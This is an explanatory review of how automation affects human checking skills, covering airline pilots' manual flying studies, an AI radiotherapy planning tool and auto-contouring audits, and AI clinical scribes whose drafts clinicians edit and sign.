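Airline pilots are the backup if the automation fails, so it matters how well they can fly and navigate without it. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

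In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to see whether pilots who fly constantly, but with automation, show the same pattern. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise, but only two also switched off the flight director, which tells the pilot what control movements to make. None practised navigating with conventional radio beacons instead of the flight computer.

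The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. When they flew arrivals by hand without the flight director, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments. They had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, a busy phase of flight. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a radio beacon and reach it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Mostly they had lost track of where they were and what came next, which the flight computer normally tracks for them.

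Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who cross-checked instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their heading |
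| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Noticing a problem was not enough. With the faulty altimeter, all five pilots who did not cross-check strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who cross-checked. Some of the seven may have checked too late, or without working out which instrument to trust. With the airspeed fault, cross-checking other airspeed indicators could not help, because they all depended on the same blocked system and agreed with one another, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot agreed with its GPS. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

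Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56). This fits the idea that people keep a skill by actively following what the automation does. With 16 pilots, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, and a pilot who is less attentive in general might score badly on both measures. The experiment also tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how much their skills had declined. A real copilot would point out problems, but the copilot in the experiment was told not to.

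Other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports on 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Average scores ranged from 3.2 out of 5 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, all below the 4 required to meet the licence standard. Yet 80% of the pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) reports on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand, without the flight director. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience did.

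These findings conflict less than they seem to. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off altitude or having the course needle at the end of its scale. A pilot whose flying had become less precise could pass that test and still fall short of the licence standard. Haslbeck and Hörmann's study is observational, so pilots with more recent practice may also differ in other ways. But it suggests that an experienced captain can't rely on thousands of hours flown long ago. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend tailored training for long-haul crews, who make few flights a month, or letting them fly short routes as well.

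### Encouraging practice without measuring it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in January 2013 with an alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations*. The FAA had found an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to promote manual flying "when appropriate". The alert was a recommendation, and airlines could choose other measures they thought equally effective.

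Three years after the FAA's alert, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the agency had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its alert had increased manual flying.

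The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, which resembles the FAA's advice, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. Policies in Europe varied just as widely. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, some operators required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

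Training did not fill the gap. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates turn on the autopilot "as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of a mistake. An evaluation flown on autopilot shows little about what the pilot can do without it.

The FAA had already introduced a rule in 2013 that required more manual flying in simulators, including arrivals and departures, but airlines had until 2019 to comply. The auditors also wanted metrics for how well pilots monitor the automation. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but did not agree to base training on metrics. In a later alert, the FAA lists the study by Casner's team as related guidance and calls for the alert's contents to become part of operating policy, training and proficiency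 checks.

### Rules that set a minimum

Some rules do require a set amount of recent practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe two such rules as they stood in 2026. A US airline pilot may not serve without having made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator must perform the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning.

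Minimums like these are easy to enforce. A missed landing shows up in the records, and the pilot cannot fly passengers until it is made up, whereas an airline could ignore the FAA's encouragement for years without anyone noticing. But people keep up whatever the rule counts, and three landings are little evidence that a pilot can navigate without the flight computer. The pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues flew regularly for airlines, and they made their worst errors in navigation, which none of them practised without the computer. Requiring five landings instead of three would not have given them that practice.

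According to Gan and Gan, the reactor rules also require every licensed operator to take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. These requirements matter because an operator can work 60 hours in a quarter without having to diagnose a fault.

People who rehearse faults may learn the exercise rather than the skill. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reviewed a 2013 NASA study that suggests a reason. The study compared the predictable emergencies of airline training with less predictable ones, and found that what pilots learned from the predictable ones might not carry over to the others. An annual test is therefore better evidence of unaided performance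 if the people taking it don't know which fault is coming.

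## Radiotherapy planning: one hospital system followed for a year

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 professionals in a five-site North American hospital system during the first 12 months of an AI radiotherapy planning tool, when its users were still working out how much to check it. The 747 experiment, by contrast, tested each pilot only once.

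### From scan to treatment plan

Radiotherapy has to give a tumour enough radiation to destroy it while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Planning starts with a CT scan, on which a radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, outlines the target. The oncologist or a colleague also outlines nearby organs that radiation could damage. The next step is to set the dose and its limits. For prostate cancer, *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example prescription of 70 gray (the unit of radiation dose) over 35 sessions. More than 95% of the target must receive at least 95% of that dose, and less than 25% of the rectum may receive 65 gray or more.

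A dosimetrist then designs a plan for how the beams will deliver the dose. Software calculates the resulting dose and draws a dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. A medical physicist looks after the machines and quality assurance, and the oncologist approves the plan.

Several plans may meet every limit, and some will spare an organ more than others. A dosimetrist can tell whether a plan is acceptable by checking it against the limits, but to find out whether a better one exists, she has to make alternatives and compare them.

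The AI tool, which Ehsan's team calls RadPlan to hide its identity, is a commercial product that proposes a first dose plan for clinicians to review and adjust. Its display shows the AI's predicted doses alongside the plan's actual doses, the best achievable doses and the protocol's targets. An alternative plan made by hand is an independent check on RadPlan's proposal, provided the dosimetrist doesn't start from that proposal.

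### How checking changed during the year

The participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight hospital administrators. The researchers observed 52 sessions in which people talked through their work as they did it. They also held 24 interviews and ran five workshops between the second and eleventh months.

In the early months, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. Several dosimetrists also began exploring fewer alternatives. One who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's plan, because it looked good enough. She later told an interviewer that she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering.

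Some of the 15% may therefore have come from checking less, since making two plans takes less time than making four. Ehsan and colleagues don't separate this saving from the time the tool itself saved. They report no errors at this stage and say plan quality stayed within acceptable bounds. But a plan within those bounds can still be worse than a third or fourth candidate would have been.

How much staff cut back on checking depended on the case. For simple tumours and standard protocols, even sceptics thought it reasonable to trust RadPlan and move faster. Staff checked complex or rare cases more closely, and one senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan altogether for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. Checking most closely where errors are most likely is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on recognising which cases are difficult, and less experienced staff sometimes felt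 too secure even in complex ones. It also doesn't help catch errors in cases that look routine.

By about the third month, participants were uneasy about accepting RadPlan's first suggestion without understanding why it was good. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan, but now he did so less often. This would weaken the checks even if people kept doing them, because a reviewer who learns what a good plan looks like mainly from RadPlan's plans no longer judges them independently.

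Around the middle of the year, people began to describe lost abilities as well as changed habits. By month 9, at least three dosimetrists said they were slower or less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI. They finished it but took longer than they used to. Ehsan's team calls the exercise informal and gives no times for it. In colonoscopy, by contrast, researchers have measured how well doctors do without the AI.

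One dosimetrist said she had become slower and would struggle to keep up with the caseload if RadPlan disappeared. But faster planning had also allowed the hospital to treat more patients, so the workload could have become too large for manual planning even if nobody had lost any skill.

### Habits that individuals kept on purpose

A minority of participants deliberately kept up some manual work. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist organised a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest won a coffee. An oncologist spent one session a week drawing outlines by hand. Another oncologist watched for instant approvals and, after three in a row, reviewed a case with the AI off.

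The weekly manual plan gives people practice, but it reveals an error in RadPlan's work only if someone also runs RadPlan on the same patient and compares the two plans. The wager makes people think before they see RadPlan's answer, and a surprising output gives them a reason to look again. But the prize goes to the person who best predicts RadPlan, not the person with the best plan, so a good player will also learn to predict RadPlan's regular errors, such as giving one organ too much dose.

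The rule about three approvals is meant to catch inattention. It has to rely on the speed of the approvals because, if 95% of plans are acceptable, three in a row will all be acceptable 86% of the time. The oncologist also has to notice the quick approvals while making them, which is hard for someone who has stopped paying attention.

Ehsan and colleagues stress that individuals started these initiatives on their own, not at the institution's direction, and that the general trend was towards complacency. The hospital set aside no time for the initiatives. When a participant argued for manual practice in a workshop, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The oncologist with the weekly contouring session described it on paper as quality assurance for the AI, although he did it to maintain his own skills.

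Planning some patients by hand may take less extra time than the administrator assumed. Suppose a dosimetrist plans 15 patients a week and used to spend two hours on each. If the 15% saving applies to her working time, RadPlan saves her 4.5 hours a week. Planning one of the patients by hand would reduce that saving by 18 minutes, or somewhat more if she is out of practice. Planning the same patient both ways would take about two extra hours, but it would also let her compare the two plans.

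A personal habit can lapse in a busy month without anyone noticing, unlike a pilot's required landings. The people who choose to practice may also not be the ones who need it most. The researchers were particularly concerned about newer dosimetrists who had not fully learned manual planning before RadPlan arrived. They don't report how many people kept up each habit, or for how long.

### Showing who decided what, and why

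When clinicians raised concerns about relying too much on RadPlan, the researchers added a display beside its predictions. It showed who had done what on a case, when and why, as well as decisions on similar earlier cases. A colleague's note might mention something the AI had no data on, such as a visa that limited how long a patient could stay for treatment. Only clinicians could see the display. They could hide their names, and the hospital kept the entries separate from its performance figures, so that the display would not be used to monitor staff.

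Participants said the display helped them judge when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves. Seeing a colleague override RadPlan also reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a sign of slipping attention. The display provides an independent check only to the extent that colleagues enter reasons from working through the case themselves. It adds very little when a colleague has just looked at RadPlan's plan and found it reasonable.

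One oncologist said that in one month his team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. This is the only count of caught errors that Ehsan and colleagues report. A catch rate would also require the number of breaches that the team missed. Breached limits are also among the easier errors to find because they show up on the histogram. The team used the log to argue successfully against a staff cut, so its members had a reason to record the AI's failures more thoroughly than its successes.

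The display was in use by about mid-year, several months before the dosimetrists reported in month 9 that their manual planning had got worse. It therefore did not prevent the decline they described. The decline might have been greater without the display, but there was no comparison group that worked without it.

In the later workshops, participants designed stronger measures, including an alert for instant approvals and monthly planning drills without the AI. Seven professionals new to the study then applied them to an invented scenario and thought the measures would help. This is some evidence that clinicians would accept the measures, but not that they work.

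### How much the study can support

The study's main strength is that researchers watched people work. The dosimetrist might never have mentioned in a survey that she was making fewer candidate plans, because she wasn't sure of it herself. Because the researchers followed staff for a year, they could also record how staff adapted after the first impression of success.

But most of the evidence for lost skill is self-reported. The interviewers asked about quicker approvals and skipped exploratory work, which may have encouraged people to remember examples. The paper counts 24 interviews and lists 24 people as interviewed, so it seems nobody was interviewed twice. The interviews can therefore show that different people described different things as the year went on, but not that any one person's account changed.

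It is also hard to tell how many people each finding is based on. The researchers logged the use of RadPlan but published no figures from the logs on how many alternatives people made or how fast they approved plans. The paper's labels for participants are unreliable in places. It calls the person who made weekly manual plans an oncologist but lists them as a physicist, and it quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14 although the list has only 12.

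Nobody counted the errors that got past the checks. In a workshop, participants recalled near misses, but Ehsan and colleagues don't describe them or say how many there were. The study gives good reason to believe that some people checked less, but it covered one tool in one hospital system and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common this was or whether any patient received a worse plan because of it.

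### Fewer edits to AI-drawn outlines

Other radiotherapy departments have measured checking at an earlier step, when organs and targets are outlined on the scan. In many departments, software now draws these outlines for staff to correct. *Retrospective Validation and Clinical Implementation of Automated Contouring* describes this workflow at a cancer centre in Texas, where physicians reviewed the software's outlines as they would a trainee doctor's. The software's draft and the final outline both stay on file, so a hospital can calculate how much staff changed.

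*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,255 patients at a London department over 18 months. About 40 people used the software, and the staff hardly changed. The share of organ outlines they left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%, mostly after the first two months.

Part of the rise had causes other than reduced checking. The department changed how it outlined the top of the thigh bone, adjusted the software's spinal cord outline, and received an updated model that drew the heart better. Without those three structures, the unedited share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

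Mason and colleagues also measured how much of each outline's surface stayed within 3 mm of the draft. With the three organs left out, the average hardly changed over the 18 months, even though far more outlines went through unedited, so the edits that disappeared must have been mostly small. This fits users' reports that they had stopped correcting places where a change would not affect the treatment. Mason's team could not tell how much of this was a conscious choice and how much was automation bias, but thought it was probably both.

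The audit identified unusual cases by looking for large edits. In one two-month period, for example, the software outlined only the lower part of the gullet in 5 of 11 patients. In every unusual case the audit found, either someone had corrected the outline or the problem had no clinical effect. This is reassuring only about the errors people noticed, because the audit counts a bad outline as a perfect match if a clinician accepts it unchanged. A fall in edits could therefore mean that the outlines improved or that clinicians missed more errors, and a rise in the approval rate is ambiguous in the same way.

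Nealon, Han and Kry (2024), in *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, tracked the edits of five individual dosimetrists, rather than a whole department, for 500 head and neck patients. Editing fell over time in only 27 of 150 charts, possibly because of automation bias. The charts appear to cover two measures for each dosimetrist on each of 15 organs, so one person's decline on one organ could count twice.

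Data from a Beijing hospital better separate the influence of a draft from its quality. In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 50 rectal cancer patients from before the hospital had automatic contouring software, 50 from after it arrived in 2018, and 50 from after an update in December 2024. They measured how closely outlines matched using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Identical outlines score 1, and two outlines of 100 cubic centimetres that share 90 score 0.90.

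For the first group, Wang and colleagues ran the 2018 model on the old scans and compared its outlines with outlines that doctors had drawn by hand without seeing the model's. The average match for organs was 0.80. When doctors edited the same model's drafts, their final outlines matched the drafts at 0.88. The model had not improved, so the most likely explanation is that the drafts influenced the doctors. After the model was updated, the match rose to 0.95. Much of that rise probably reflects better outlines from the model. Two senior oncologists, who did not know which model had drawn each outline, rated 20 of 21 unedited cases from the new model as needing minor edits at most, compared with 6 of 21 from the old one.

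A draft's influence can be helpful. In a separate test on 21 patients, doctors who edited the old model's drafts came closer to the reference outlines of organs (0.90) than doctors who worked by hand (0.85). The reference outlines were those the hospital had used for treatment after senior review. If some of them had started as AI drafts, the test would favour the doctors who used AI.

Arjmandi's team tested two oncologists against a reference that a panel of three experts drew together. Each oncologist outlined 25 prostate patients by hand and, at least two months later, edited AI drafts for the same patients. The figures are average Dice coefficients against the panel's outline, with the first oncologist's result before the second's:

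| Outline | AI draft | Drawn by hand | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | 0.74 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.91 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.93 |

The drafts for the bladder and the femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones) were already good and needed little editing. Both oncologists improved the prostate draft, but closed only about two-thirds of the gap between it and their own manual outlines. They had drawn more accurate outlines by hand, so lack of skill doesn't explain why they stopped editing. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias, or a deliberate judgement that the outline was good enough.

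The two oncologists also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts, partly because both started from the same software-generated draft. Their Dice coefficient for the prostate rose from 0.78 to 0.89, while each oncologist's outline moved further from the panel's. A department that measured quality by agreement between doctors would have recorded an improvement.

Clinicians can make the check more independent by using evidence the software did not have. In breast radiotherapy, *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model* found that checking target outlines took longer in routine work than in a pilot study. One reason was that oncologists consulted extra scans and surgical and pathology reports, which were not available to them in the pilot, to locate the affected lymph nodes.

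Inaccurate outlines matter less if they don't change the treatment. When Arjmandi's team made new plans for nine patients per oncologist, using each set of outlines, all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. But planning software calculates the dose to the target as drawn, and the edited AI outlines tended to make the middle of the prostate too small. The safety margin around the target may cover a small omission, but if it doesn't, a plan can meet all the criteria and still give part of the prostate too little radiation.

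## Clinical notes and social-work records: editing drafts and keeping a second record

A clinical note is harder to check afterwards than a radiotherapy outline. The radiotherapy department keeps the scan, so a doctor can redraw the outline a year later and see how good the software's version was. A clinical note describes a conversation, and the only other evidence of what was said may be the memories of the people in the room and a recording, which the provider may delete.

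AI scribes, which draft the note from what people say during the visit, are already common. In a survey reported by Medical Economics (2026), 40% of 598 UK general practitioners said they were using one.

### From conversation to signed note

Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a note under the usual headings: the patient's history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. In the assessment and plan, the clinician records what she thinks is wrong and what to do about it. She reads the draft, makes any changes she wants and signs it.

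In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied Abridge, an AI scribe that lets a physician highlight a passage of the note and see the matching part of the transcript. The physician can quickly compare the two, but the same system produces both. On the company's own benchmark, the speech recognition gets 97% of medical terms right. When it mishears a term, the note and the transcript will contain the same mistake. To find that error, the physician needs the audio, the patient's chart or her own memory.

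Some mistakes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where the scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. But after another patient talked about their cancer history, the cardiologist's draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which a tired reader could miss because it sounds like something a doctor would write.

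A draft can also reverse a decision. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist in San Francisco, gave an example in her slides for a 2026 workshop, published in *AI in Clinical Practice*. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus." *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found a related failure in one consultation, where two products recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

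Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A physician checking a draft can see a wrong diagnosis of diabetes on the page, but if the draft leaves out the patient's weight loss, she has to remember it unprompted. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in their letter *AI Scribe Safety* that such gaps can spread after signing, as other clinicians copy the note, summarise it in referrals or feed it into another AI tool. If the note leaves out breathlessness, the next doctor may never learn that the patient mentioned it.

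*For the record*, a review of the technology, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not carry over to AI scribes, whose language models write fluent sentences even when the content is wrong.

### The pilot behind two well-known figures

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Discussions of scribes often pair two findings from the pilot, that 94.7% of notes had no serious error and that nearly 15% went through without edits. A commentary, *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), presents them as a sign that doctors are tempted to stop checking a tool this accurate.

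The 94.7% comes from 356 drafts that the physicians rated themselves. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and Taylor and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as serious:

| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious error of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Something invented | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
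| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts had at least one serious error. Omissions were the most common kind of error, but invented details were more often serious (22%, compared with 11% of omissions). One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

The 94.7% therefore describes drafts before correction, not the notes that physicians signed. It also depends on what the physicians noticed, since they usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit, without a second reviewer. If they had forgotten a detail that the scribe left out, the draft counted as complete.

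The 15% comes from a different set of notes, the only 960 for which the vendor could supply editing data. Physicians left 143 of these unedited, but Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the 143 contained an error. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could have left far more than 15% unedited without letting through an error they would have recognised.

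Physicians edited 85% of drafts but saw errors in only 32%. If the two sets of notes behind these figures are similar, physicians edited at least 53% of drafts without seeing any of the four kinds of error. The pilot cannot show that anyone stopped checking, because it lasted two months and Taylor and colleagues report no trend over time.

Other audits give very different error rates, partly because auditors count errors differently. In *One note in three*, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes had a verified failure, depending on the standard the auditors applied. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in that audit but 54% to 86% in others. To compare its scribe with another hospital's, a hospital would first need to know whether both counted the same things.

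### What clinicians change, and why

In the Davis pilot, the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and the median note had 9% of its words changed.

This measure counts every word equally. Changing "continue" to "stop" in a 300-word note alters 0.3% of the words. A physician who shortens a few sentences might change 27 words, or 9%, and still leave the wrong drug in the note.

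*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, Irvine, compared 71,173 sections of AI-drafted notes with the final versions. It counted everyday terms such as "high blood pressure" and clinical terms such as "hypertension". Of the 207 clinicians, 175 were moderate editors, who cut an average of about 17 everyday terms per section. Another 28 cut about 133, which suggests that they rewrote the drafts. The remaining four made no changes to the terms counted, but they may still have corrected a dose, because the study did not count numbers. The clinicians' specialties did not explain the differences.

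Everyday and clinical terms both fell by nearly 30%, so clinicians were mostly shortening the drafts. They directly replaced only about 1.2% of the everyday terms they deleted with clinical equivalents.

Editing could therefore look mostly cosmetic. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, found otherwise when they read 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the same university. The edits touched tests and orders in 40% of passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 12% involved a change of terminology and 7% a change of style. (A passage could count in several categories.)

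The two results can both be right, because Cho's team counted words and Guo's counted passages. Deleting a paragraph removes dozens of words, while correcting a dose changes one number. But an edit about medication does not necessarily fix a mistake. It could add a detail nobody said aloud, or remove a correct mention of a drug that was irrelevant to the visit. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the draft or the edited version was right.

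Some edits are hard to classify as either wording changes or factual corrections. Clinicians often changed "due to" to "likely due to", and *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that their edits added such hedges more often than they removed them. The added word lets the next doctor know that the cause is still uncertain. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) sorts edits to hospital summaries differently, separating those most clinicians would make from personal preferences. That is closer to what a safety audit needs, although an edit most clinicians would make may still reflect a shared preference, such as for shorter notes.

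Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Seventeen mentioned editing to protect the accuracy of the record, for example when a draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. More mentioned making the note professional and quick to read (26) or meeting billing, coding or legal requirements (25). Heavy editing may therefore reflect a careful check or just a preference for shorter paragraphs.

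Editing also varies by setting. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 notes and added eight words for every one they deleted, whereas the Irvine clinicians mostly deleted text. An editing rate that is normal in one clinic could therefore be a warning sign in another.

### Messages to patients

AI tools also draft replies and follow-up messages to patients. Checking these can be harder than checking a visit note, because a doctor working through an inbox may not remember the patient and has to open the chart. No other clinician reads the message before it goes to the patient, who may act on it.

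In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes and patient messages from simulated cases, some drafted by an AI system called g-AMIE and the rest by clinicians. The reviewers saw no clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message in 55% of cases, compared with 58% for physicians' messages and 45% for those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

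Across all the drafts, the reviewers believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. But an independent panel compared the notes before and after editing and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Many of the edits only made the text shorter. The edits may have had a benefit too small for the study to detect, but reviewers' belief that an edit matters is weak evidence that it does. The comparison also doesn't show what share of the drafts' errors the reviewers caught.

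### Following the same clinicians for months

Few studies track how editing changes as clinicians get used to an AI scribe. The largest, by Aslim and colleagues, followed 1,868 physicians in a US hospital network from May 2024 to November 2025. Physicians left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged throughout. With experience, they changed less of the text. They also became more likely to keep a draft, by about 5 percentage points in months two to five and about 12 points in months six to twelve, compared with their first month.

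Aslim and colleagues describe this as "deepening reliance" and interpret it favourably, as physicians learning to work with the tool. They did not measure whether the signed notes were accurate, so the figures could also reflect a decline in checking. The share of unaltered text also covers only the drafts that physicians kept, in about 29% of sessions, so it doesn't fall when a physician discards a bad draft and writes her own note.

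*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' first two months with the rest of an 18-month study in Sweden. The median editing time was 93 seconds and did not fall significantly. However, the analysis left out 138,196 notes with no recorded editing time, so the median could hold steady even if clinicians edited a smaller share of their notes. For example, if a clinician edited 70 of her 100 notes in the first month and 40 of 100 in the last, spending 93 seconds on each one she edited, the median would not change.

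Editing time also misses much of the checking. Sanmark and colleagues measured from the first edit to the last, so two minutes of careful reading followed by a single correction would register as almost no time, and a phone call between two edits would be counted as editing. Some of the paper's authors worked for the scribe's vendor, but a researcher with no ties to the company did the statistics.

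*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports another trial, in which revisions per note fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians started using AI. The paper takes this as a sign that AI did not add to the burden of review. But revisions also fell among physicians without AI, from 1.27 to 1.23, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

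Edits can fall for at least five reasons, and only one of them makes the record less safe:

| What changed | Edits | Errors in signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe makes fewer mistakes | Fall | Fall |
| The clinician says more of her findings aloud, so the draft is more complete | Fall | Fall |
| The clinician stops polishing the wording | Fall | No change |
| The clinician stops using the scribe for sections she always had to rewrite | Fall | Little change |
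| The clinician reads the draft less carefully | Fall | Rise |

All five are plausible. For example, Abridge releases new models, and Irvine clinicians told Guo's team that they had learned to say "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm" when a patient pointed to it.

A physician's edit rate can also stay steady while she catches fewer serious errors. Suppose she signs 80 notes a month of 300 words each and changes 9% of the words, or 2,160. If 5.3% of drafts have a serious error, as in the Davis pilot, she gets about four of them a month. If her catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the serious errors she misses rise from 0.4 a month to 2.1. But she makes only 1.7 fewer corrections, and at five words each, her monthly total falls by about nine words, too few for a manager to notice in the editing data.

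Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring both heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in vigilance. This can show a hospital where to look, especially if a physician who used to edit most notes suddenly stops. But using the edited note as the standard of accuracy is misleading, because any error the clinician missed then counts as correct output. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) does this for a telehealth company's scribe, treating the submitted notes as the ground truth because clinicians have to review each one thoroughly.

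### Responsibility and time

Guidance on AI scribes usually leaves responsibility with the person who signs. For example, 2025 guidance from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, quoted by Bala, makes clinicians responsible for what goes into the record and warns that they are "susceptible to automation bias" when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete. This responsibility gives clinicians a reason to check the output, but they still have to find the time.

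At 240 words a minute, reading a 168-word emergency note takes 42 seconds. Progress notes in Yazdany's slides average 5,961 characters, or nearly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. Lee, an emergency physician, gives an illustrative, unmeasured example of a doctor who signs a note in five seconds between patients, which is enough time to read about 20 words at that speed.

Hospitals may also fill the time a scribe saves with more appointments. In Aslim's study, physicians spent less time writing notes and saw five or six more patients a month. If managers plan on those extra appointments, a physician who goes back to checking every draft against the transcript will fall behind.

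The Swedish scribe enforces a review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the medical record. This prevents clinicians from signing a note after five seconds, but they can spend the time looking at something else. The scribe also lets managers see how often staff edit and transfer notes, though the edit rate is again hard to interpret.

### Paper and other second records

Hospital staff also keep records outside the system, though often for reasons other than catching errors. Silja Vase spent two years following doctors, secretaries and IT staff at a Danish hospital that used speech recognition for dictated notes. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors' workload* (2026), some doctors print records and mark them with a special code so that secretaries can schedule X-rays and other tests.

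Doctors use the printouts to tell secretaries which tests to book. Secretaries used to book the tests as they typed what doctors dictated, but they stopped working through each note once speech recognition software did the typing. The printouts would still be useful if the software never made a mistake, so their continued use is weak evidence of whether doctors trust it.

The old arrangement may also have caught errors by accident. If a note about the right knee included a request for an X-ray of the left, the secretary typing it could ask the doctor which was correct. A secretary working from a marked printout might still notice the mismatch, but only if she reads beyond the marks.

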